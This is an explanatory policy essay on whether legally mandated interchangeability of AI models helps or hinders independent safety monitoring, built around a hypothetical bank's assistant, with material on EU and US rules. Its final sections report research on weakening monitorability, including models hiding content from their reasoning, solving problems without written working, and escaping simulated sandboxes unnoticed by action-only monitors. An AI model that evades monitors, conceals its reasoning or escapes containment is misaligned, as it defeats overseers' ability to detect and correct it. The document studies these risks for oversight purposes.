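# Does mandated model interchangeability help or hinder independent safety monitoring?

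## What does it mean to make AI models interchangeable, and who monitors them?

Model interchangeability is the ability to replace one AI model with another in a working system with little effort or expense. A company that has built software on one provider's model can then move to a competitor's without rebuilding the software. Governments care about this because a few companies make the most capable models. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders and notes that they increasingly compete with the startups that pay them for access. According to an OECD policy brief on AI markets, much of the economic gain expected from AI depends on whether users can switch products cheaply. Some laws already promote interchangeability, and some proposals would go further.

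Models make mistakes and people misuse them, so many organisations run a second system to check the first. An outside monitor is a system or team, independent of the model's provider, that checks what a model receives, writes or does and can flag or block it. People disagree about whether a legal duty to make models replaceable would help or undercut such monitors. In their July 2024 *Joint Statement on Competition in Generative AI Foundation Models and AI Products*, which the Benton Institute reposted, the competition authorities of the EU, the UK and the US favoured interoperability and promised to scrutinise closely any claim that it harms privacy or security. This puts the burden of proof on those who make such claims, but it doesn't settle whether they are right.

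### The parts of one working system

A hypothetical bank has an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions and can block a lost card. The bank pays provider A to use the underlying model, which it reaches through software called a gateway, and hires a separate firm to monitor the assistant. Provider B now offers a cheaper model, and the bank is considering switching.

The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The Act also defines a "downstream provider", who builds somebody else's model into a system. A bank that puts its own name on an assistant built on A's model could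 well be both deployer and downstream provider.

Suppose a customer reports a lost card. The bank's application sends the message, along with the bank's instructions and a list of tools the model may use, through a model API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model and receive its answers. To block the card, the model returns a tool call, a structured request to run software that contains a tool's name and the details to fill in. The bank's own software then decides whether to run it, so the model cannot block the card by itself. The *Specification* of Open Responses, a shared format for model APIs, gives the example of a tool call named "sendEmail" with a recipient, a subject and a body.

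Many models also write out text while working towards an answer, which counts as visible reasoning if others can read it. The Open Responses format lets a provider return the raw text, a summary, an encrypted version that the customer cannot read, or nothing.

The Open Responses format launched on 15 January 2026. It builds on OpenAI's own interface, and its backers include Nvidia, AWS, Hugging Face and Databricks. They say that providers' APIs have converged on the same building blocks, such as messages and tool calls, but that each provider encodes them differently. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026) says the aim is to make it easy to switch between proprietary and open-source models without rewriting integration code.

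A gateway, which is software that passes requests from one application to any of several models, has a similar effect. OpenRouter, a commercial example, routes requests to hundreds of models through a single API and access key, according to the documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents. According to Real Python's *How to Use the OpenRouter API to Access Multiple AI Models*, programmers can switch models there without changing their application's code. To switch from A to B, the bank might only have to change a model's name in a settings file.

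That makes the format interchangeable, but not necessarily the behaviour. Even the format can vary, as Strands Agents warns that "compatible" connections have quirks and that some features may work differently. The switching cost, which is what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing provider, therefore does not fall to zero when no rewriting is needed. The bank would still have to find out how B's model treats its customers.

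The monitoring firm's main tool is a guardrail classifier, a model trained to label requests or answers as allowed or not allowed. For example, it might block an answer that reveals another customer's balance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) class such tools as content filters in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with input from over 100 experts. They rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that the filters need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

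### Three things a rule can make replaceable

Debates about AI "portability" and "interoperability" treat as one several things that a law could require separately. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, a connection between systems, from regulatory interoperability, which is consistency between the rules of different countries or bodies. Neither is quite the same as interchangeability. For example, two assistants may be able to exchange messages even though neither could do the other's job.

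One thing that can be replaced is the model behind an application, as in the bank's case. *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), from the Data Transfer Initiative, an organisation that promotes the movement of personal data between services, describes an AI agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything around the model, including tools, memory, files, and guardrails, meaning policies and permissions that limit action. If the bank replaces A's model with B's, it keeps the harness, including its own guardrails, but loses any safety behaviour that A trained into the model or ran on A's servers.

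Assistants on devices are different because replacing one changes both the model and the harness, including the guardrails. A rival to a phone's built-in assistant is also of little use unless the operating system lets it do what the built-in one could, such as act inside other apps. The European Commission's July 2026 decision on Android concerns this kind of replacement.

Interchangeability also involves the user's data and history. The Data Transfer Initiative reports that people can usually download their chat histories, that Claude can import and export its "memory" of a user, and that Google has published guidance for bringing such data into Gemini. European data protection law also calls for companies to send data directly to one another, but according to the Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), this has rarely happened in practice. Moving a history need not change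 any model, but it gives a new recipient a record that can be very intimate. The Initiative worries that services will encourage people to do this without safeguards, though it has a stake in the question because it runs a registry that vets recipients.

In *The future of AI hinges on data portability and APIs* (2025), the same organisation had distinguished between consumers who use a provider's own product, who need to take their data with them, and businesses that build on a model, which need to be able to change the underlying API.

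None of this gives anyone a right to attach a monitor. Such a right would oblige somebody to let a third party read the traffic between user and model, and perhaps stop a message, whereas a rule that makes provider B accept requests in A's format does not. This hardly matters for the bank, because its requests and answers pass through software it controls, and within the limits of privacy law it can copy them to whichever firm it hires. A phone owner is in a much weaker position, since the traffic runs from the assistant to its maker's servers and neither the maker nor the operating system's vendor has to open it to anyone. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the common protocols now connecting agents to tools and to each other are "useful carriers" but do not by themselves settle authorisation, policy or accountability.

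### Where a monitor can sit

Bengio and colleagues list the points at which a deployer can monitor a running system: the hardware, the users' behaviour, inputs and outputs, the model's internal computations and its reasoning text. When there is a warning, the deployer can log it, filter the content, flag it or shut the system down. Few deployers can access all of these points, and what a monitor can do depends largely on which ones it can access.

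Provider A has the deepest view because it can inspect the model's internals and spot patterns of abuse that spread across many customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of what large providers offer, reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google's Vertex AI keeps them for 90 days in its standard tier. Customers can sometimes opt out, as with OpenAI's arrangements that exclude their content from the logs or retain none of it. But a provider does not always know a customer's contracts, approval chain or local regulations, as Wang (2026) observes in *Final Authority in AI Governance*. Wang works for a company and argues for a governance design that Wang created, but this observation doesn't depend on the design.

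A monitor at the gateway sees every request and answer that passes through it, whichever model wrote the answer. Hopes for outside monitoring rest mostly on this position. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes a "sidecar", a program that runs alongside an agent and examines its actions before they take effect. Because the sidecar sits outside the agent, the same security layer can cover different models and frameworks without changes to each agent. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a similar design and acknowledges that its guarantee covers only actions that pass through the instrumented points. If one department of the bank buys its own access key and calls provider B directly, the monitor at the gateway does not see those calls.

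A monitor inside the bank's application has access to information that the gateway may lack, including who the customer is, whether the card has already been blocked, and whether the software ran the tool call or only received it. It can also hold a payment until an employee approves it. But each deployer has to build or fit this monitor for itself.

A monitor on the device could watch what an assistant does in other apps, which no gateway would show. It needs permission from the operating system's vendor, which may sell its own assistant. A monitor on the device is of little use to the bank, whose assistant runs on a website.

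An outside evaluator works apart from the live traffic. It might send provider B's model a few thousand test questions before the bank moves, or audit how A runs its safety work. It can warn the bank against using B, but it cannot stop a bad answer during live use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that such assessments complement a provider's internal processes and do not replace them, and that outsiders bring independent methods and fresh perspectives.

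How well monitoring works depends on the adversary. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of skill with four roles (developer, deployer, user, and someone who retrains or rebuilds the system). He rated output filtering adequate against two of the twelve, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second rater, who re-rated how ready seven of the mechanisms were for use, agreed exactly on five. The general pattern is still plausible. Most of the mechanisms already have a commercial basis, but they work when the deployer cooperates, as a bank that wants its assistant monitored would.

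### What makes a monitor independent

"Independent" here means independent of the model's provider, and it comes in degrees. It helps to ask who pays the monitor, who can switch it off, and whose data it depends on. For the bank's system the usual answers look like this:

| Position | Who pays | Who can switch it off | Whose data it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside provider A | Provider A | Provider A | Provider A's |
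| At the gateway | The bank | The bank or the gateway's operator | Whatever A returns and the gateway passes on |
| In the bank's application | The bank | The bank | The bank's records, plus whatever A returns |
| On a customer's device | The device's maker, an app's maker or the customer | The operating system's vendor | Whatever the operating system exposes |
| Outside evaluator | A developer, a buyer or a donor | The developer, by ending special access | Public API access, or what the developer chooses to share |

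The most debated question is who funds the monitors, chiefly the evaluators and auditors. Several American proposals would license private bodies to certify AI developers, and LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifier. Its alternative is compulsory liability insurance, under which an insurer would risk its own money on its judgement of a developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have the leading companies pay into a common fund. Assessors would then depend less on any single company, although the industry would still pay for them. A third option is philanthropy. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the institute's funders include foundations, an AI insurance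 company, and current and former non-executive employees of AI companies.

The bank's monitoring firm avoids that conflict because provider A doesn't pay it. It has a different conflict because the bank pays it, and the bank can cancel the contract or ask for fewer alarms if it finds them tiresome. The firm also needs A's cooperation for anything that only A can show, such as readable reasoning. If the firm's guardrail classifier runs on a model that A supplies, the firm is less independent of A than it appears from the contract.

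### Two predictions

Those who expect mandated interchangeability to help monitoring can argue as follows. Call it the portable-monitor prediction.

1. A rule makes providers accept requests and return answers and tool calls in a common format.
2. A monitor that reads this format can work outside the model. It needs no separate connection for each provider.
3. One monitoring product can therefore serve many deployers on many models, which makes it cheaper and lets more firms enter the business.
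4. A deployer that can leave its provider can also insist on monitoring, and can drop a provider that obstructs it.
5. So more AI systems end up under checks that their providers do not control.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) supports the early steps of the argument by describing protocols that already keep tool interfaces the same regardless of the underlying model. The argument depends most on the second step's assumption that a monitor which can read B's answers will also judge them correctly. A classifier tuned on A's typical outputs might misjudge B's. The common format also has to include the information the monitor needs, and in Open Responses the reasoning text is optional.

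The opposing argument, the weak-model prediction, starts from the same rule.

1. A common format lowers switching costs, so deployers and users change models more often.
2. They choose mainly by price, speed and visible quality, because safety is hard for a buyer to see.
3. Some of the models within easy reach have weaker safeguards.
4. Each swap creates a combination of model, gateway, application and monitor that perhaps nobody has tested as a whole.
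5. So less safe models spread, and when harm occurs, each company can point to a part that another company supplied.

On the third step, Bengio and colleagues report that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have safeguards that are easier to remove and are harder to monitor in use. Open Responses lists local models among those its format can reach. There is also some support for the fourth and fifth steps. Bengio and colleagues describe limited information sharing between companies along the supply chain. A speaker at the event behind Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* pointed out that a flaw in a model API affects every deployer that uses the API, and that it is unclear whom the finder should tell. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* mentions a weak point that common protocols introduce, which is impostor tools whose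 names imitate legitimate ones.

The second step is the weakest. The Data Transfer Initiative says that people now choose AI services based on values rather than performance, sometimes in quick reaction to the news. If safety is among those values, easier switching could lead customers to leave a careless provider. But this observation is about consumers, and a bank's purchasing department may behave quite differently.

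*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues for interoperability but lists security vulnerabilities and legal uncertainty among its drawbacks. This is probably the right way to treat the two predictions, since both can come true. The bank could move to provider B and keep its monitor running without a day's interruption, but end up with an assistant that complies with more dangerous requests than the old one did.

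## Which rules already require models or their providers to be replaceable?

Both predictions assume a law that requires providers to accept requests in a common format. The rules that existed by late 2026 mostly just set the terms on which customers can leave a provider. The EU's Data Act bars cloud providers from obstructing customers who leave. In the United States, a new clause in federal contracts gives government buyers time to test a replacement model before the old one is withdrawn. The EU's July 2026 decision on Android, by contrast, concerns assistants on phones.

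### What the Data Act gives a departing customer

The Data Act has applied since September 2025. Its Chapter VI covers switching between "data processing services", which roughly means cloud computing. Gauci's *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* says the Act defines such a service as one that gives customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources. The resources must be configurable, scalable and elastic, and customers must be able to obtain and release them quickly with little effort. Whether a model API fits this definition is debatable.

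Suppose for now that it does, and that the bank wants to move from provider A to provider B. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, a law firm's annotated copy of the text, sets out what the bank could demand. Under the contract, A can make the bank wait at most two months before the switch begins. The switch should take at most 30 days, during which A has to keep the service running, help the bank, and tell it about known risks to continuity. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, A has 14 working days to explain why and can then take up to seven months. The bank can also extend the period once. Afterwards, the bank has at least another 30 days to collect its data before A erases it. Until 12 January 2027, A may charge the bank only what the switch directly costs A, and from that date it may charge nothing for the switch.

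The chapter also protects customers who want to use several providers at once, such as through a gateway. But many customers of model APIs pay for what they use and have no fixed term, so they could leave A at any time without these rights. The rights matter more to a bank that has committed to a year's spending or has stored a lot of material on A's servers.

The right to records is probably the most useful part for a monitor. Under Recital 82, exportable data includes at least the input and output data generated by the customer's use, along with metadata. The bank could take several months of real conversations, run the customers' messages through B's model, and have its monitoring firm review the answers before any customer sees them. The right adds nothing if the bank has kept its own logs. A may withhold its trade secrets, and also security data whose export would expose it to attack.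 Its internal records of suspected abuse might well fall under that exception.

Gauci reads the Act more narrowly, as giving no way to obtain training data, model weights or model outputs "as such". This reading relies on a recital that excludes information a company derives with complex proprietary algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with Chapter VI's own recital, which expressly includes output data. The bank seems to have a fairly strong claim to its past conversations but a weak one to a version of A's model that A has fine-tuned for it.

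None of this makes B's model behave like A's. The Act comes close with the concept of functional equivalence, which means that the customer regains a minimum level of functionality after the switch, and that the new service gives a materially comparable outcome for the same input where the two services share features. But Article 30 requires only providers of bare infrastructure, such as servers, networks and virtual machines, to take all reasonable measures to help the customer achieve it. Other providers have the lighter duty of offering open interfaces, free of charge and on equal terms, to their customers and to the providers those customers are moving to.

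A model API almost certainly belongs in the lighter group, because the customer gets a working model rather than an empty server. A therefore has to open its interface, but B does not have to copy it. Functional equivalence also seems very hard to enforce for language models. Given the same message about a lost card, A's model might ask the customer to confirm, while B's might block the card at once. Whether those outcomes are "materially comparable" depends on what the bank wanted.

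Article 30 still leaves one way for a common format to become compulsory. Providers in the lighter group must make their services compatible with EU common specifications or harmonised standards after the EU publishes them for that type of service. A standard for model APIs would make the first step of the portable-monitor prediction a legal requirement without a new act of parliament. Its effect on monitoring would depend largely on whether the standard included anything a monitor needs.

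### Is a model API a cloud service?

Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that whether the Data Act covers a service depends on what the service does and how a company sells it, not on whether it is marketed as AI. A business that buys a model API pays by the token (a fragment of text), signs up without help, and uses as much or as little as it likes. Gauci says it is, in substance, buying computing power. Model platforms run by the big cloud companies, such as Amazon Bedrock, are an even clearer case because the cloud they run on is already a data processing service. A consumer chatbot probably falls outside that definition because the user is buying answers.

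According to Gauci, the European Commission's FAQ on the Act (version 1.4, January 2026) suggests that not all online software qualifies and that a service must meet every element of the definition. The FAQ gives music streaming as an example of a service outside the definition, because the customer pays to receive music, not to use configurable computing resources.

A metered model API easily passes most of this test, because access is on demand, customers share the machines, and capacity grows and shrinks with use. Whether it is "configurable" is doubtful, since the bank can choose a model, limit the length of its answers and write its instructions, but has no control over the machines. A sceptic could say that the bank, like a music subscriber, is paying to receive something, in this case text. One reply is that the bank builds its own product on the API, much as it would on a rented server,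 while music subscribers only listen.

The definition does not draw that distinction, so a court might not accept the reply. Gauci's conclusion therefore probably holds for models the bank rents through a cloud platform, but is less certain for an API it buys directly from the developer. Gauci concedes that the FAQ is not binding and that much depends on how the EU's Court of Justice interprets "configurable" and "elastic".

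Business versions of chatbots fall between ordinary chatbots and cloud services. The more a customer can manage workspaces, set retention periods and deploy its own fine-tuned models, the more the product resembles a cloud service. A provider may be exempt from the switching duties if it custom-builds most of an assistant's main features for one client, but not if it sells a catalogue product. An ordinary chatbot user probably has no rights under Chapter VI.

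People who talk to an assistant in a car or smart home may have a different right, because the Act covers virtual assistants that interact with a connected product and gives users access to the data this generates. A car owner could perhaps pass those records to an outside firm for checking, but access to the data would not include a right to block what the assistant does next.

The EU may still change the Data Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus that would strengthen companies' grounds for refusing to reveal trade secrets and merge other data laws into the Act. Gauci, writing while the proposal was still under negotiation, expected it to tighten the Act's outer limits. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026 according to The National Law Review, is a separate measure that amends the AI Act.

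### What the US government asks of its suppliers

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, included replaceability requirements in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required contractors to use open and standard data formats and APIs, and to avoid proprietary technology that would make the government dependent on one vendor. Agencies would also have had to be able to export their data, including conversation histories, in a form that another system could rebuild. This came closer to requiring a common format than anything in the Data Act, although GSA did not name one.

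The same draft barred AI systems from refusing a request because of the contractor's or model provider's "discretionary policies". The law firm Jones Walker explains that the government wants to get what it pays for, free of a vendor's commercial or political calculations. The firm connects the rule to the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, which is the background to the Pentagon's replacement of Claude. GSA added that the rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. Presumably, then, a model could have kept the refusals its developer had trained into it, but a separate filter that enforced the vendor's own usage policy, the kind of safeguard that is easiest to detach from a model, would have had to be removed.

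Other paragraphs would have helped whoever was checking the system. They required the system to summarise its intermediate steps and identify which model it had routed a request to, and why. They gave contractors seven days to report any change they identified that weakened guardrails. They also let the government run its own tests on the system as its staff used it, without having to show the contractor the questions, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

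But the draft also required contractors to have "eyes off" procedures that let people review government data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Under such a rule, a provider's abuse team could not routinely read flagged conversations, though automated checks could continue.

GSA published a revised clause on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and asked for comments by 3 August. The revised clause covers only large language models that process government data. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it also narrows the government's licence and adds protection for trade secrets, source code and model weights. GSA also asked whether the clause adequately addresses foreign-controlled models that could change covertly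 while the contractor stays the same.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on refusals survived this revision. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists it among the provisions that stayed largely unchanged, along with portability and interoperability. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the ban was removed, as does *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

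The final version of GSA's AI acquisition policy took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the agency issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) discusses the policy's paragraphs on testing and change.

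| Provision | March draft | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Open APIs and data export | A duty on contractors and model providers | Still in the June draft, according to Letson and colleagues |
| No refusals under a vendor's own policies | A ban, but no duty to retrain | Disputed for the June draft |
| Summaries of steps and model routing | A duty, with reasons for routing | In the final clause, but only for what the system performs and records |
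| Notice of weaker guardrails | Seven days after the contractor identifies the change | In the final clause |
| Access to a successor model before a swap | "Reasonable effort" to give 30 days, or 15 for minor versions | In the final clause |
| The government's own tests | On the system in use, at any time | In the final clause, with "best efforts" to supply the tools |

Neither Will nor Zava says that the final clause bans refusals or imposes a general duty to use open APIs. That is only weak evidence that GSA dropped these requirements, since neither account covers every paragraph of the clause.

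The surviving provisions have limits. The seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies a change, so the agency may learn of a weaker guardrail only after its staff have used the model for weeks. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. The summaries must be available through a documented API, which a monitoring tool could read, but the clause includes a warning that they are not a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning.

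An outside monitoring firm would also have to accept obligations. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says that contractors must pass the clause down to subcontractors that do "operation and monitoring tasks" on a model processing government data. This is reasonable, because such a firm might read everything an agency types. But it also makes the business harder to enter, which weakens the portable-monitor prediction that many monitors would compete.

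### The compatibility that exists without a law

A mandate can be credited only with the interchangeability it adds to what the market already provides, which is quite a lot. Providers copy one another's API formats, Open Responses tries to turn the copied formats into a shared specification, and gateways translate between formats that still differ.

The Model Context Protocol does something similar for tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. The bank would write one small program, called a server, that offers its card-blocking tool. An application that supports the protocol connects to the server and retrieves each tool's name, description and the inputs it needs. The application passes this list to the model. If the model calls the card-blocking tool, the application forwards the call to the server and returns the result to the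 model. None of these steps depends on which company made the model, so the bank does not have to rewrite the tool when it moves from A to B.

Customers also have to change models when providers retire them. Zava reports that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, to close on the same day. A customer that had built its tests in the dashboard would have needed to rebuild them just when it might want to test a replacement model. The untested combinations in the weak-model prediction can therefore arise without a mandate or a change of provider.

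A rule that only required a common format would therefore add little for a customer like the bank. The Data Act also makes it cheaper to leave a provider and gives customers a claim to past records. GSA's clause adds time to test and a right to do so, which the market does not reliably supply. Those provisions are more useful to a monitor than a common format, and a legislator could adopt them without making models any easier to swap.

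### Proposals, and the case against a mandate

Most proposals to go further start from concerns about competition. Ramzanali and Wheeler, writing for Brookings, want to stop model providers from favouring some of the businesses that depend on them over others. A duty to treat those businesses fairly could help monitors even if it didn't mention them. If the bank's monitoring firm runs its guardrail classifier on A's model, the firm is one of A's customers. Without such a duty, A could raise the firm's price or cut it off to favour A's own safety product.

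The Data Transfer Initiative argues for portable data and replaceable APIs, with one safety check, its registry of vetted recipients. The vetting assesses whether a company can be trusted with a chat history, so a company could pass it while offering a model that gives dangerous advice.

Opponents of mandates can argue that the convergence that has already happened leaves no problem for a mandate to solve. They can also argue that a legally required format would become outdated. Providers are still changing how they return reasoning and tool calls, so a standard written too early might omit information that monitors later need. Opponents also object to compliance costs. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, told GSA that the agency's June draft could burden small businesses disproportionately and that its duties for developers of open-weight models were unworkable. If such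 duties drive suppliers away, buyers will have less choice, even though the rule is meant to give them more.

The EU's experience with cloud computing is the main evidence on the other side. A 2018 regulation encouraged providers to write voluntary codes on switching. The Data Act later made the duties compulsory because, according to Recital 79, uptake of the codes was limited and open standards and interfaces were generally lacking. This argument applies only partly to model APIs, which have converged much further than cloud services had. But much of that convergence depends on a format that OpenAI designed and can change, and no customer has a right to have it maintained.

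## What must an outside monitor see, and would a common interface show it?

Even a legally protected format would help the bank's monitoring firm only if it carried the information the firm needs. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The interface limits monitorability because a monitor cannot read a field that the provider leaves out. The model also limits it because the model may do much of its work without putting it into text.

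### What each signal adds

Every model API has to supply the text of requests and answers, since that is what the customer pays for. The bank's monitor can use this text to catch a leaked balance or a customer asking for help with fraud, but it needs the whole conversation. Some interfaces let an application send only the newest message, with a reference to earlier ones that the provider stores, in which case a monitor at the gateway has to keep its own copy. The text can also be wrong about what happened, such as when an assistant writes that it has blocked a card but the bank's software never ran the command.

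Tool calls and their results would expose that mistake. The bank's software runs the call, so provider A cannot hide it. The result goes back to the model in the next request, where the gateway can read it. A monitor can stop a forbidden action before it happens and check afterwards that the answer matches the result. It cannot rely on this for tools that the provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, because the customer sees only what the provider returns.

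Simple classifiers struggle with long sequences of tool calls, so companies often use a language model as the monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this common practice and say the monitor may review an agent's actions, its reasoning, or both. The evaluator METR says in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use such monitors.

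A tool call doesn't show why the model made it. If an assistant used by the bank's staff exports 200 customer records, an employee may have asked for them, or the model may have misread a request for two. The model's visible reasoning, usually called its chain of thought, often shows which happened. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But depending on it is risky, because *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue.

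Access to a model's reasoning varies by provider. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google returned summaries of their main models' reasoning, while the Chinese company DeepSeek returned the reasoning text itself.

Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in the text. A model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. Suppose a customer has two cards and the model chooses to block the one ending in 4417. If it gave that number a probability of 0.52 and the other card's number 0.46, it was close to guessing, however confident the sentence sounds. Without probabilities, a monitor can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, but this requires extra model runs.

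But these probabilities measure how likely the model is to use a particular wording, not whether the claim is true. The model splits probability among sentences that mean the same thing, so a low figure may only show that it had several ways to say something. The probabilities are also not always available. In 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for some models but not for its reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not return them at all.

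Activations are the numbers that a network computes between reading a request and writing each token. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, to recognise signs of deception that don't appear in the text. Jordan Taylor thinks testers can usually find goals that someone has deliberately hidden in a model, provided the model has some awareness of those goals. Taylor, who is giving a personal view and not AISI's, lists inspecting the model's internals among the methods.

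The large commercial APIs do not return activations. An outside firm can get them only for an open-weight model that it or the bank runs. This complicates the weak-model prediction, because the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove are also those that outsiders can examine most deeply without the developer's permission. A common format would not change much, since a probe trained on one network's activations does not work on another's without adaptation.

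The monitoring firm can use the exact model version to check whether its earlier tests still apply, though the version doesn't help it judge any single answer. Without the version, if the assistant starts making more mistakes, the firm cannot tell whether the model has changed or customers are asking harder questions. Providers commonly sell dated versions, along with general names that point to the newest one. A bank that uses a general name may get a new model without asking for one.

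European rules help a little with this. Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which they document each model's name, version and release date. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies building on the model must get the necessary documentation within 14 days of asking, unless there is a legitimate reason for delay. This documentation describes the model, but it doesn't identify which version wrote a particular answer.

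### Why providers hide the reasoning

The commercial reason for hiding a strong model's reasoning is that a rival can collect it on many problems and train a cheaper model to imitate it. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. But a monitor needs only to read the reasoning, so a provider could restrict access to firms that sign a contract not to train on it. The provider could also run the monitoring firm's classifier on its own servers and return just the verdict, which would keep the text private but make the monitor less independent.

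Providers can also cite privacy, because reasoning may repeat a customer's personal details or instructions that the application's developer wants to keep secret. This is a good reason not to show the text to everyone who uses the assistant, but a weak reason to withhold it from the bank, which sent the provider most of those details.

The safety argument is harder to answer. Raw reasoning can contain dangerous material that the model leaves out of its final answer. And if customers could read the raw text, a provider would want it to be polite and presentable and might train the model accordingly, which would probably make the text less revealing. Experimental evidence supports this worry. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studied models with deliberately induced flaws, including some whose reasoning had become less informative under direct pressure from a monitor.

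One reply is that a provider can show customers a summary of the model's reasoning and give the monitor the original, as long as it keeps the monitor's verdicts out of training. Interchangeability could make it harder to keep them out. If many deployers used the same monitoring product and chose the model that set off the fewest alarms, every provider would have a commercial reason to train for fewer alarms. Some would do this by improving the model's behavior, but others might only make its reasoning look better.

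### How much the reasoning still reveals

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, among others, recommended investing in reading models' reasoning but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. The evidence was still fairly reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little ability to shape their written reasoning when told to, which makes it more trustworthy as evidence.

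The outlook worsened later in the year. In May, AISI published *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew partly on 25 expert interviews and warned that oversight of AI could become harder. In September, OpenAI's standard tests showed that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

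Tests of this kind give a monitor the reasoning from many episodes in which the researchers already know whether the model misbehaved. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, scores the result by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of bad episodes flagged) × (share of good episodes cleared)

A monitor that flags 90% of the bad episodes and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72. One that flags every episode scores zero because it clears none of the good ones. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. An outside evaluator could use them on provider B's model before the bank switches, but only if B lets the evaluator read the model's reasoning.

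On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best among the tested models solved problems estimated to take the student about 6 minutes. This matters because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot check reasoning the model does not write out.

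In another experiment, AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what software can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name Derwent, reached 32%.

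The 45% figure leaves out episodes in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its episodes. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the episodes there (0.45 × 0.36). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

A monitoring firm that gets no reasoning from provider A is in roughly the same position as AISI's action-only monitor. The missing reasoning probably matters little for an assistant that can only answer questions and block cards, since most of what could go wrong would appear in its few tool calls. It would matter much more if the bank gave an agent broad access to its internal systems.

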